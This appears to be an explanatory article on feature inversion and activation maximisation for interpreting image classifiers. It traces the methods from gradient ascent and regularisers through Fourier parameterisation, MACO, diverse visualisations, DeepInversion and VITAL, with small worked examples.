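# Improved feature inversion and activation maximisation for interpreting neural networks

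## What activation maximisation and feature inversion do

Activation maximisation and feature inversion are methods from interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what goes on inside a neural network. Both study a trained network by building inputs for it, usually images. Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond strongly. Feature inversion takes numbers the network has already computed for an image and constructs a picture that accounts for them, traditionally by searching for an image that produces the same numbers. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Researchers had inverted small networks since the late 1980s, and Mahendran and Vedaldi extended the idea to large image classifiers in *Understanding Deep Image Representations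 by Inverting Them* (2014).

A simpler way to find out what a part of a network responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that get the strongest response. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes two limits of this approach. If a photograph of a bird on a branch gets a strong response, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch caused it, and the collection may not contain the images that would settle the question. Searching over all possible images avoids both limits, but that freedom also causes most of the difficulties with these methods.

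### Units, activations and gradients

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories. It computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers from the previous one. A neuron, the basic unit of a layer, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and, in many image networks, replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Many image networks are also convolutional, which means that they slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. The filter's outputs at all positions make up a channel.

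A unit here is the part of the network a researcher wants to explain. It may be a neuron, a channel, an output class or a learned direction in a layer. Its activation is the number, or array of numbers, that it produces for a given input. The target model is the network under study. It is already trained, and neither method changes its weights.

Both methods change the image instead, so they need a direction in which to change it. Brightening one pixel slightly raises or lowers a unit's activation slightly, and the change in activation divided by the change in brightness is the derivative for that pixel. The gradient collects these derivatives for all the pixels and points in the direction in which the activation rises fastest. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes this one in a single backward pass through the network.

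### Climbing the gradient

Erhan and colleagues posed the problem of finding, among all images of a fixed length, the one that most activates a given unit. An image's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, so a longer image is roughly one with more contrast.

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
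3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the activation no longer rises by much.

The image that most strongly activates a first-layer neuron can be calculated directly. The neuron's total is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image of a given norm is proportional to the weights. Deeper layers require a search. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, on networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have had many separate peaks. The starts no longer agreed on 20 × 20 pixel patches, and they suspected that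 the method had worked earlier because the data were so simple.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In place of a fixed length they used a penalty, and searched for the image x that maximises

S(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S(x) is the score of the chosen class, ‖x‖ is the length of the image and λ is a number that the researcher picks. Such a penalty is a regulariser: it discourages unwanted images, whatever the unit's response to them. The search started from an image of zeros, which for this network stood for the average training photograph, and at the end they added that average back.

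S(x) is the raw class score. Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A search can therefore raise the probability of "goose" by lowering the other scores, without making the image more like a goose. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and got poorer images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from raw scores, though they say the reason may be that the softmax is harder to optimise through.

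The same method works for any unit with a gradient, including a whole channel or layer. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer's activations that a second network finds by learning to rebuild those activations from a few active parts. The objective is still the activation minus a penalty on large pixel values, but *SALVE* also subtracts a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

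### Reproducing activations

Feature inversion in its original form needs a source image and a layer. Write Φ(x) for the list of all the activations in that layer when the input is x, and Φ₀ for the list that the source image produced. Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for the image that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

The first term is the squared distance between the two lists, which is zero when they match exactly. R is a regulariser that favours natural-looking images, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise, so everything it recovers about the source image must come from Φ₀ or the regulariser. Each step moves the image against the gradient of the whole expression, using a running average of recent gradients to smooth the path. The search runs for a few hundred steps at a fixed step size, then continues at a smaller one.

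*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) treats feature inversion and activation maximisation as cases of the same optimisation problem. Both search for an image that minimises a loss plus a regulariser. For inversion, the loss is the distance between the image's features and the target features. Activation maximisation replaces this distance with the negative of a single activation, so the search increases that activation instead of matching a target value.

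### A unit with two pixels

All of this fits into an example small enough to do by hand. Take an "image" of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a unit with the activation

f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Wherever the activation is above zero, its gradient is (2, 1), so brightening the first pixel raises it twice as much as brightening the second. Without a limit on the image, the search would never end because the activation keeps growing with the pixel values, so we cap the image's length at 1. We start from (0.6, 0.8), where f is 1. A step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (0.8, 0.9), which is too long, so we rescale it to about (0.66, 0.75), where f is 1.08. The next round raises f to 1.13. The search levels off at about (0.89, 0.45), the point of length 1 in the direction of the weights, where f is about 1.24.

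That answer depends on the cap as well as the unit. A cap of 2 would have given (1.79, 0.89) and an activation of 3.47, while Simonyan and colleagues' penalty with λ = 1 would have given (1, 0.5). The direction stays the same here, but in a deep network a change of length can push other neurons above or below zero and so change the pattern too. The starting point also matters. At (0, 0) the total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Small changes to the pixels don't change that output, so a search that starts there never moves. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximising the total before the nonlinearity.

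Feature inversion looks for an image that gives the same activation as some source image. Suppose the source image gave this unit an activation of 1. Every point on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 also does, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 1). Each is a preimage, an input that yields the given activation, and choosing among them requires an extra rule. Preferring the image with the smallest norm selects (0.8, 0.4), while preferring neighbouring pixels to be equal selects (0.67, 0.67). A rule that favours some images over others regardless of the target model is called an image prior. Adding the prior as a penalty also makes the match less accurate. For example, minimising (f(x) − 1)² + 0.1‖x‖² gives (0.78, 0.39), where the activation is 0.96.

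In real networks, far more inputs can produce nearly the same output. The classifier that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted takes colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, about 155,000 numbers, and ends in a layer of 1,000. They show five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from that last layer, all practically equivalent to the network. They treat this as a finding rather than a defect, because the differences show what the layer has discarded, such as the position and number of copies of an object. For the same reason, in their later paper they score a reconstruction by its activations and not by its resemblance to the source photograph.

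Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) study the whole collection in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*. Their inverse set contains every natural-looking image that puts a unit's activation within a chosen range. For the two-pixel unit and a range above zero, it would be a band between two parallel lines, cut off at the limits of pixel brightness. For a real unit, nobody can write the set down, so one has to sample it.

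The prior visibly affected Mahendran and Vedaldi's own results. At the last layer, the average mismatch in activations fell from 8.5% with the strong regulariser they preferred to 5.3% with one a hundredth as strong. But when they lowered the regulariser considerably, the images barely resembled anything natural, even though the inversions remained very accurate. They chose the regulariser strengths partly by looking at the images.

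### Why an unconstrained search produces noise

Activation maximisation has the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues show that starting from a random image and climbing the gradient of a standard classifier's "bell pepper" output, with no regulariser, produces an image that looks like static. The classifier still labels it "bell pepper", with a high activation.

This kind of static is high-frequency, meaning that brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the gradient, by contrast, often has large high-frequency components, and every step of the search adds some of them to the image.

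Some of this comes from the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At that stride, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed outputs is −1 for one pixel in every four and 1 for the rest. The gradient therefore forms a regular grid, even though the input is a uniform square. With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights and have a gradient of 2.

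Max-pooling, another common way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the gradient passes back to only that value's position. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that the high-frequency content of the gradient in ResNet50, a widely used classifier, jumped at each max-pooling step between the network's blocks. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the whole cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling markedly changed the frequency profile. They were studying maps of which pixels matter to a decision, but activation maximisation follows the same kind of gradient.

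This explains the grain in the gradient, but not why the finished static activates the unit so strongly. Part of the reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit took a weighted sum of all 155,000 pixel values, with weights of 0.01 whose signs varied irregularly across the image. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the total by about 15, and the shift would look like faint noise. Training does little to rule out such responses, because it constrains the network only on images like the training images. Mahendran and Vedaldi later described the network as "unspecified" outside them. Adversarial examples show the same weakness. They are real photographs changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but a network puts them in an entirely different class, for example classifying a school bus as an ostrich. Olah and colleagues think the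 static is closely related to adversarial examples, and wrote in 2017 that nobody fully understood why its patterns form.

When the search returns static, it is still working correctly, because its objective is a high activation and static produces one. Later methods constrain the image, sometimes by restricting its frequencies, or perform the inversion with a second network trained to decode activations.

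### Discriminativeness, fidelity and realism

A visualisation, the image that either method produces, can be cleaner and easier to look at without being a better account of the unit, so this section distinguishes three properties. Discriminativeness is how well an explanation distinguishes its own unit or class from others. Fidelity is how well it reflects what the target model responds to and computes. Realism is how closely a visualisation resembles natural images.

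Erhan and colleagues had already tested discriminativeness by feeding the pattern for each unit back into the network and recording how strongly every other unit responded. Most patterns excited mainly their own unit. Large classifiers can fail such a test. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike. The image could show a flawless antelope and accurately indicate what raises the hartebeest score, but still leave out whatever distinguishes the two animals. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose maximising the softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues had rejected this because the probability can rise when rival scores fall, but that effect is desirable when the goal is a discriminative image.

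An image can also be perfectly recognisable and have no fidelity. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) rewired a classifier so that activation maximisation on one unit produced a donut, although on natural images the unit responded to feathers and not to donuts. They designed the network to mislead, so it proves only that such a gap is possible. The reverse case, fidelity without realism, occurs in networks that nobody has manipulated. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* generated images and sounds whose activations at one stage of a model matched those of a natural image or sound. When the matched stage was a late one, people often could not recognise the results at all, even though that stage of the model treats each one as the same as the natural original.

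Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, formalise this conflict. They look for a distribution of images that stays as close as possible to that of natural images while its average activation reaches a set level, a condition they call faithfulness. Optimising only for activation can produce high-frequency noise, while optimising only for closeness produces ordinary pictures unrelated to the unit. Faithfulness is a weaker requirement than fidelity, though, because the donut would meet it by activating the rewired unit. The donut can be recognised as misleading because photographs of donuts do not activate that unit. High activations call for some caution even in a network that has not been manipulated. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán note that natural images seldom reach them, and an image that maximises activation may reveal little about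 the range in which the unit normally works.

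## Limiting the search to natural-looking images

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, described a search that started from random noise and adjusted it to raise a classifier's score for "banana". It worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistics with photographs, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Under that constraint, the images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but seemingly always with a weightlifter's arm attached, a mistake that images resembling static would not have revealed. Perhaps the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm.

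A second network trained to generate realistic images can constrain the search, and so can a simple rule about what photographs are like. Researchers tried many such rules, usually because the previous one had left a visible flaw.

### Penalties on pixel size and on neighbouring differences

Simonyan and colleagues used the penalty λ‖x‖², which sums the squares of the pixel values. Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced the square with the sixth power. Doubling a pixel's value then multiplies its penalty by 64 instead of 4, so the penalty is tiny for ordinary values and large for extreme ones. Their later paper adds a hard cap at twice the typical pixel magnitude. The cap didn't work well alone, because pixels tended to pile up at the limit.

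Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that activation maximisation needs such a limit more in networks without normalisation layers. These layers cancel out any overall scaling of the image. Without them, activations grow with the range of pixel values, as they did for the two-pixel unit.

A penalty on pixel size can't recognise static, however. It depends only on the values of the pixels and not on their positions, so a photograph and a random shuffle of its pixels cost exactly the same. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore added a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

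R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

Here x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, the sum runs over all pixels, and β is a number the researcher picks. The standard version has β = 1. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a single row. The penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten steps of 0.1. If ten pixels alternate between 0 and 1, the penalty is 9. The standard penalty therefore discourages static but allows sharp edges.

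That tolerance produced spikes when Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a layer with β = 1. Spikes are small isolated dots at the positions where the network samples the image while shrinking it. With β = 1, the penalty is no larger for a sharp change than for a gradual one, and in two dimensions it is smallest when the change has a short boundary, as a dot does. With β = 2, the penalty for the sudden jump is still 1, but the total for the ten small steps is only 0.1, so the search spreads changes out. This removed the spikes but made the edges look washed out. Values of β below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better but make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on 2.

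In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) followed every step that raised the activation with 100 iterations of a second algorithm to find a smoother image close to the current one. They judged by eye that total variation alone gave fairly good images, better than those from earlier methods. *SALVE* (2025) still combines total variation with a pixel-size penalty.

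### Blurring the image as it forms

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, left the objective as it was and cleaned up the image after each step instead:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here a is the unit's activation, η is the step size, and r is any operation that returns a slightly more regular image. This covers more cases than a penalty does, because some useful operations are not the gradient of any penalty. They tried four:

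- multiplying the whole image by a number slightly below 1, which has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty;
- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings;
- setting the pixels with the smallest values to zero;
- setting the pixels that contribute least to the activation to zero.

The last two deal with a side effect of gradient ascent. Almost every pixel has some gradient, so the background fills up with patterns that each raise the activation a little. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would require blanking it and running the network again, which means more than 51,000 runs for an image of 227 × 227 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimated the contribution by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient.

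They then generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by eye. The combination they liked best shrank the image by 0.01% per step, blurred it every fourth step and set no pixels to zero. They report that sets of these images nearly always let one guess the class, but this was their own impression and they did not test it with other people.

Yosinski and colleagues also offer a tentative explanation for the high frequencies in the gradient, besides the strides and pooling described earlier. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds of filter may therefore need much larger weights on the high-frequency ones. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights, which would amplify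 its high frequencies.

Blurring also softens real edges, since they are high-frequency too. A bilateral filter averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, so it preserves edges better. Nguyen and colleagues kept the ordinary blur but reduced its radius during the search and shifted the image randomly between steps. Heavy blur at the start leads the search towards images with more overall structure, and lighter blur later lets detail return. They found this worked as well as total variation.

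### Shifting, rotating and rescaling during the search

The random shifts, usually called jitter, are an idea that Mahendran and Vedaldi credit to Mordvintsev and colleagues. At each step, the search moves the image by a few pixels in a random direction before passing it to the network. In feature inversion, the loss becomes

E_τ[ ‖Φ(shift(x, τ)) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² ],

where τ is the random shift and E_τ stands for the average over all possible shifts. Computing that average would take far too many runs, so each step draws one shift and the average emerges over many steps.

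Randomly shifting the image at each step helps remove the grid that the 2 × 2 filter from *Smooth Deep Saliency* left in the gradient at a stride of 2. Suppose each step shifts the image by 0 or 1 pixels in each direction, with equal chances. Each pixel then lines up with each of the four weights (1, 1, 1 and −1) in a quarter of the steps on average, so the average gradient is 0.5 at every pixel and no longer contains the grid.

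Mahendran and Vedaldi got crisper images with jitter, especially in activation maximisation. For inversion, they turned off jitter for a final 50 steps, which slightly improved the match in activations.

*Feature Visualization* generalises the idea. If an image activates a unit only when each pixel is in exactly the right place, a small rotation will ruin the effect, whereas an eye or a wheel will survive it. Before every step, Olah and colleagues did the following:

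1. pad the image by 16 pixels;
2. shift it by up to 16 pixels;
3. rescale it by up to 5% in either direction;
4. rotate it by up to 5 degrees in either direction;
5. shift it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. crop off the padding.

They found that even small transformations were very effective, especially in combination with some other restraint on high frequencies.

### Searching in the space of frequencies

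Olah and colleagues' own way of restraining high frequencies was to change the coordinates of the search. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which look like soft parallel stripes. Each wave has a frequency, a direction, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). One complex number can hold a wave's magnitude and phase. The search adjusts these numbers instead of the pixels, and the inverse transform, F⁻¹, adds up the waves to produce the image.

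Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the method as

z* = argmax E_τ[ L(τ(F⁻¹(z ⊙ w))) ], x* = F⁻¹(z* ⊙ w).

L is the activation that the search maximises, τ is a random transformation, z is the list of complex numbers that the search adjusts, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list w contains a fixed scale for each wave, large for low frequencies and small for high ones. Low frequencies dominate photographs, so Olah and colleagues chose the scales to give all frequencies equal energy in the new coordinates.

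The scale w affects how fast each wave can change. Let u = wz be a wave's coefficient in the image and g the gradient of the activation with respect to u. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is wg, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes z by ηwg and u by ηw²g. Given the same g, a wave with w = 0.1 grows a hundred times more slowly than one with w = 1. Olah and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which evens out the step sizes of different coordinates, so the factor there would be closer to ten.

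Searching over z does not change which images are best, because every image corresponds to exactly one z and a peak remains a peak under any choice of coordinates. Blurring does move the peaks, since Olah and colleagues describe it as equivalent to a penalty on each wave according to its frequency. A change of coordinates, which specialists in optimisation call preconditioning, alters only the route the search takes. But a deep network has many peaks, and the route determines which one the search reaches.

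For the two-pixel unit from earlier, with the activation max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the penalty ‖x‖², the best image is (1, 0.5). At (0.5, 0.5), the gradient of the whole objective is (1, 0), so an ordinary search starting there brightens only the first pixel at first. A two-pixel image has two "waves", the average of the pixels and the difference between them. If w is 1 for the average and 0.5 for the difference, the difference changes at a quarter of its normal speed, and the first step goes in the direction (0.625, 0.375). Both pixels brighten at first and the contrast between them develops later, but the search still ends at (1, 0.5).

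Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and replaced the three colour channels with mixtures that vary independently.

Their images improved a lot and took shape faster, though they warn that a fair comparison is hard because each method needs its own settings. They were also unsure whether the new coordinates only speed up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same result. But with every other regulariser switched off, the Fourier coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

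### MACO: fixing the magnitudes and searching the phases

Slowing down the high frequencies doesn't keep them out if the gradient strengthens them at every step. Fel and colleagues found that this happens in newer networks. They applied the Fourier method to a vision transformer, a classifier that cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. They made ten visualisations for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset, averaged the magnitudes of their waves, and did the same for ImageNet's photographs. The visualisations had far more energy in the high frequencies. Fel and colleagues didn't see this in older convolutional networks such as VGG, and they suggest that the scaling by w may stop working in very deep models.

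Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation), takes the magnitudes out of the search altogether. Any complex number can be written as re^(iφ), where r is its magnitude and φ its phase. MACO sets r to the average magnitude of that wave over a collection of natural images and searches only over φ:

φ* = argmax E_τ[ L(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))) ], where r = E_x[ |F(x)| ]

The second average runs over the photographs x in the collection. The visualisation is F⁻¹(r e^(iφ*)). The magnitudes need computing only once and can be reused for any unit in any network. The search has half as many numbers to adjust. The method also has no penalty weight λ or scales w to tune.

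Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. Phase determines where the waves line up. When many crests coincide they form an edge, while the same waves with random phases add up to a cloudy texture. So the search can still produce odd images even when the magnitudes are natural. The magnitudes do fix the overall contrast, because an image's length depends only on the magnitudes of its waves. This makes Erhan and colleagues' separate rescaling step unnecessary, although individual pixels can still take extreme values.

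MACO keeps two random transformations:

- Noise: it adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel.
- Cropping: it cuts out a random part of the image, on average 25% of it, and enlarges that part to the network's input size.

The search runs for 256 steps. Olah and colleagues used ten times as many, though on different networks. Because the crop can land almost anywhere, most regions of the image have to activate the unit on their own. This probably favours images that repeat the same pattern throughout.

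Fel and colleagues do say that visualisations often contain repeated or unimportant elements, and they add a transparency map to help viewers ignore them. The search needs the gradient of the activation with respect to the phases, and backpropagation reaches the phases by way of the pixels:

∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

The search already computes the pixel gradient ∂L/∂x at every step, so MACO stores these gradients and averages them over the whole search. Regions where the average is large stay opaque in the final picture, and regions where it is small fade out. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) had already introduced transparent visualisations, but according to Fel and colleagues that approach took extra programming and computation. MACO's transparency map is applied to the finished picture and doesn't affect the search. It shows where the unit's gradient was strong during the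 search, which is a reasonable guide to what matters in the final image but not a direct measurement of it.

MACO did better than the Fourier method in its authors' automatic tests and in their study with participants. They still warn that a realistic picture may not be a good explanation, and that an informative one may have to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to reveal a spurious feature. A classifier might recognise one class by a faint regular grid that a certain camera leaves on its photographs. A clear picture of the grid would put most of its energy into a few high-frequency waves, but MACO fixes those waves at their average strength. Ordinary subjects are also affected, though less severely. Photographs of a clear sky and a striped awning have very different spectra, but MACO gives every visualisation the same spectrum.

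### Showing more than one trigger of a unit

All of these methods normally return one image per unit, but many units respond to several different things. Simonyan and colleagues had noticed that a single image mixed different aspects of a class. Restarting from different noise often produces much the same image, as Erhan and colleagues found. A related flaw is that the images repeat parts of an object. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that hand-made rules match only the local statistics of photographs, so an image for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of pepper and no whole one. Adding another shiny green patch is an easier way to raise the activation than arranging the patches into a whole pepper.

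*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* blames part of this on an ambiguous target. The "bell pepper" class contains red, green and yellow peppers, whole and cut, alone and in piles. If nothing tells the search which to draw, one corner of the image may develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore changed the starting image:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the layer before the class scores.
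2. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, an algorithm that puts similar lists close together.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten blurry averages, with total variation and jitter.

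For "grocery store", this generated images of rows of produce, a cashier, and a storefront seen from the car park. For "movie theater", it generated rows of seats and the facade by day and by night. The colours were also more natural, and backgrounds changed from class to class, which they seldom did in earlier work.

Since the averages come from real photographs, some of this variety could come from the starting images and not from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues considered that an average of 15 photographs might contain faint copies of all of them, and that the search might just recover one. They tested this by starting from blends of two photographs from different clusters. The search usually produced one type of image or the other, but with different details, such as a different number of ostriches. Sometimes it moved away from the starting image completely. Stuffed and cut peppers turned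 into whole ones, and for the "ostrich" unit, a start made mostly from wild dogs, cows and giraffes turned into ostriches. So the network clearly contributes a lot to the picture. The broad layout and colours are harder to attribute, and Nguyen and colleagues say their observations don't establish why the averages help.

The pictures can also become less specific to their target class. Some of the "grocery store" images showed rows of fruit, and the network's top labels for two of them were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. The antelope image that fits both "hartebeest" and "impala" has the same weakness.

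The method had mixed success on hidden units. For a hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. The pictures showed no noticeable variety in the first two layers and became increasingly diverse from the third layer on. But in the two hidden layers closest to the output, many units produced nearly the same picture from every starting image. One unit produced something like a turtle with goggles, whether the starting image came from human faces or from cars. The images that activated this unit most included turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells and trucks. The unit might respond to several unrelated things, or to a curved outline that they all share. Two methods for highlighting the responsible pixels didn't settle which explanation is right.

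The researcher chooses the number of clusters, so the number of pictures doesn't show how many facets the unit has. Nguyen and colleagues leave the true number as an open problem.

The same paper targets repetition directly with center-biased regularization. Heavy smoothing tends to produce a single blurred object in the middle of the image. The search therefore starts with heavy smoothing, then reduces it, enlarges the canvas from 227 to 327 pixels across and updates the centre more often than the edges. This left far fewer duplicated fragments but couldn't guarantee a single object. Combining it with the averaged starting images brought no substantial further improvement, perhaps because the averages already suggest one central object.

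Olah and colleagues encourage variety through the objective. They optimise several images of the same unit at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. To compare two images, they take a layer of the network and compute a Gram matrix for each image, a table with one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G(i, j) = Σ over positions of (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

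The table records which channels are active together but not where, because the sum runs over all positions. The diversity term is

C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖),

where a and b run over the images and each table counts as one long list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two with nothing in common. Take a layer with two channels and an image that activates only channel 1. A second image with the same pattern in another corner has the same table, so their similarity is 1 and the search gains nothing by moving the pattern. A second image that activates only channel 2 has a similarity of 0 to the first.

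In one case, a diverse set of visualisations corrected a wrong impression. The single visualisation of a unit suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and downward curves. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Visualisations of another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such mixtures as a sign that single neurons may not be the right parts of a network to interpret.

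Pushing the images to differ can also create differences unrelated to the unit. Olah and colleagues saw irrelevant details such as eyes appear, and the images for a ball unit didn't separate neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues add that there is no principled way to choose how different the images should be or how to measure the difference. Olah and colleagues think clusters of photographs divide a unit's triggers more naturally, but these clusters may be less useful for predicting how the network will behave on other data.

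## Matching the activations of real images

MACO gives a visualisation the spectrum of an average photograph, but a jumble of repeated fragments can have that spectrum too. The constraints so far all apply to pixels or spatial frequencies, and it is hard to describe an eye or a wheel in those terms. The target model's layers describe them better, since many of their channels respond to textures and parts of objects. One can therefore run photographs through the network, record what the activations normally look like, and search for an image that produces similar ones. This is close to feature inversion, except that the target summarises the activations of many photographs, not just one.

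### DeepInversion: matching means and variances

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, wanted to train a new network to imitate an existing one without the original training photographs. They needed substitute images, and they noticed that many trained networks contain a summary of the originals in their batch normalisation layers. These layers shift and rescale each channel to a standard mean and variance. During training, they compute each channel's mean and variance from every batch of images and keep running averages of both, which remain in the finished network.

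Their method, DeepInversion, starts from noise and searches for a batch of images x that minimises

L(x, y) + R(x) + α Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ ).

L is a classification loss, which is small when the network assigns the images to their intended classes y. R combines the usual penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values. For each layer l, μ_l(x) and σ²_l(x) are the channel means and variances over the generated batch, m_l and v_l are the corresponding stored values, and α sets the weight of the matching term.

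Yin and colleagues tested the images by training new networks on them, in one test using CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. A network trained on images made with the classification loss alone classified 13.6% of real photographs correctly. Adding the pixel penalties raised this to 30.0%, and also matching the stored statistics raised it to 91.4%, compared with 95.4% for the original network. They also made images from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and showed them to other classifiers. VGG-11, which has a different design, put 80.1% of these images in the intended class, but only 6.7% of those made without matching the statistics. So the images contain features that other networks also use.

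DeepInversion uses the statistics stored by batch normalisation layers, but one can also compute these statistics from real images. This could extend the method to networks that don't store them, such as vision transformers, which normally use layer normalisation and compute a new mean and variance for each input. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the new network reached 83.6% with statistics from 100 photographs, compared with 84.4% with the stored values. A single photograph gave 61.8%. Yin and colleagues designed DeepInversion to work without real images, but interpretability researchers usually have some.

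The statistics also describe the whole training set, so they are the same for "goose" and "volcano", and only the classification loss steers the search towards one or the other. A single picture of a goose shouldn't have the average statistics of 1,000 classes, although a large mixed batch might. Yin and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures in batches of more than a thousand.

Yin and colleagues noticed that the pictures had similar colours and backgrounds, such as plain green for grass and blue for ocean. This could mean that the classifier keeps little information about backgrounds. But every search started from the same kind of noise, which they say could also explain the similarity.

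Finally, a mean and a variance give little information about how activations are spread over an image. Yin and colleagues assumed that activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which these two numbers describe completely. But different patterns can share the same mean and variance. In a channel with ten positions, one value of 10 and nine of 0 give a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, and so do five values of 4 and five of −2. An image with one clear eye and an image with many half-formed eyes could therefore satisfy the condition equally well.

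### VITAL: matching every value by rank

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, examined the activations of real images and found that they don't consistently follow a Gaussian or any other standard shape. They therefore match all the values in a channel. For an output class, the method works as follows:

1. Pick 50 training photographs of the class at random. These are the reference images.
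2. Run them through the target model and record the activations at several depths, for example after each of five blocks in ResNet50.
3. Sort the values within each channel of each photograph, then average the sorted lists, largest with largest and smallest with smallest.
4. Run an image of random noise through the same network.
5. Give each of its activations a target, which is the averaged reference value of the same rank in the same channel.
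6. Compute the mean squared difference between activations and targets, add this up over the layers, and add small penalties on total variation and pixel size.
7. Backpropagate this loss to the pixels, update the image, and repeat from step 4 with the new image, shifting it slightly at random each time.

An inner unit has no labelled images, so Görgün and colleagues cut the training images into patches, enlarge them, and score each patch by the unit's average activation over all positions. They keep the 50 highest-scoring patches, with at most one from each image.

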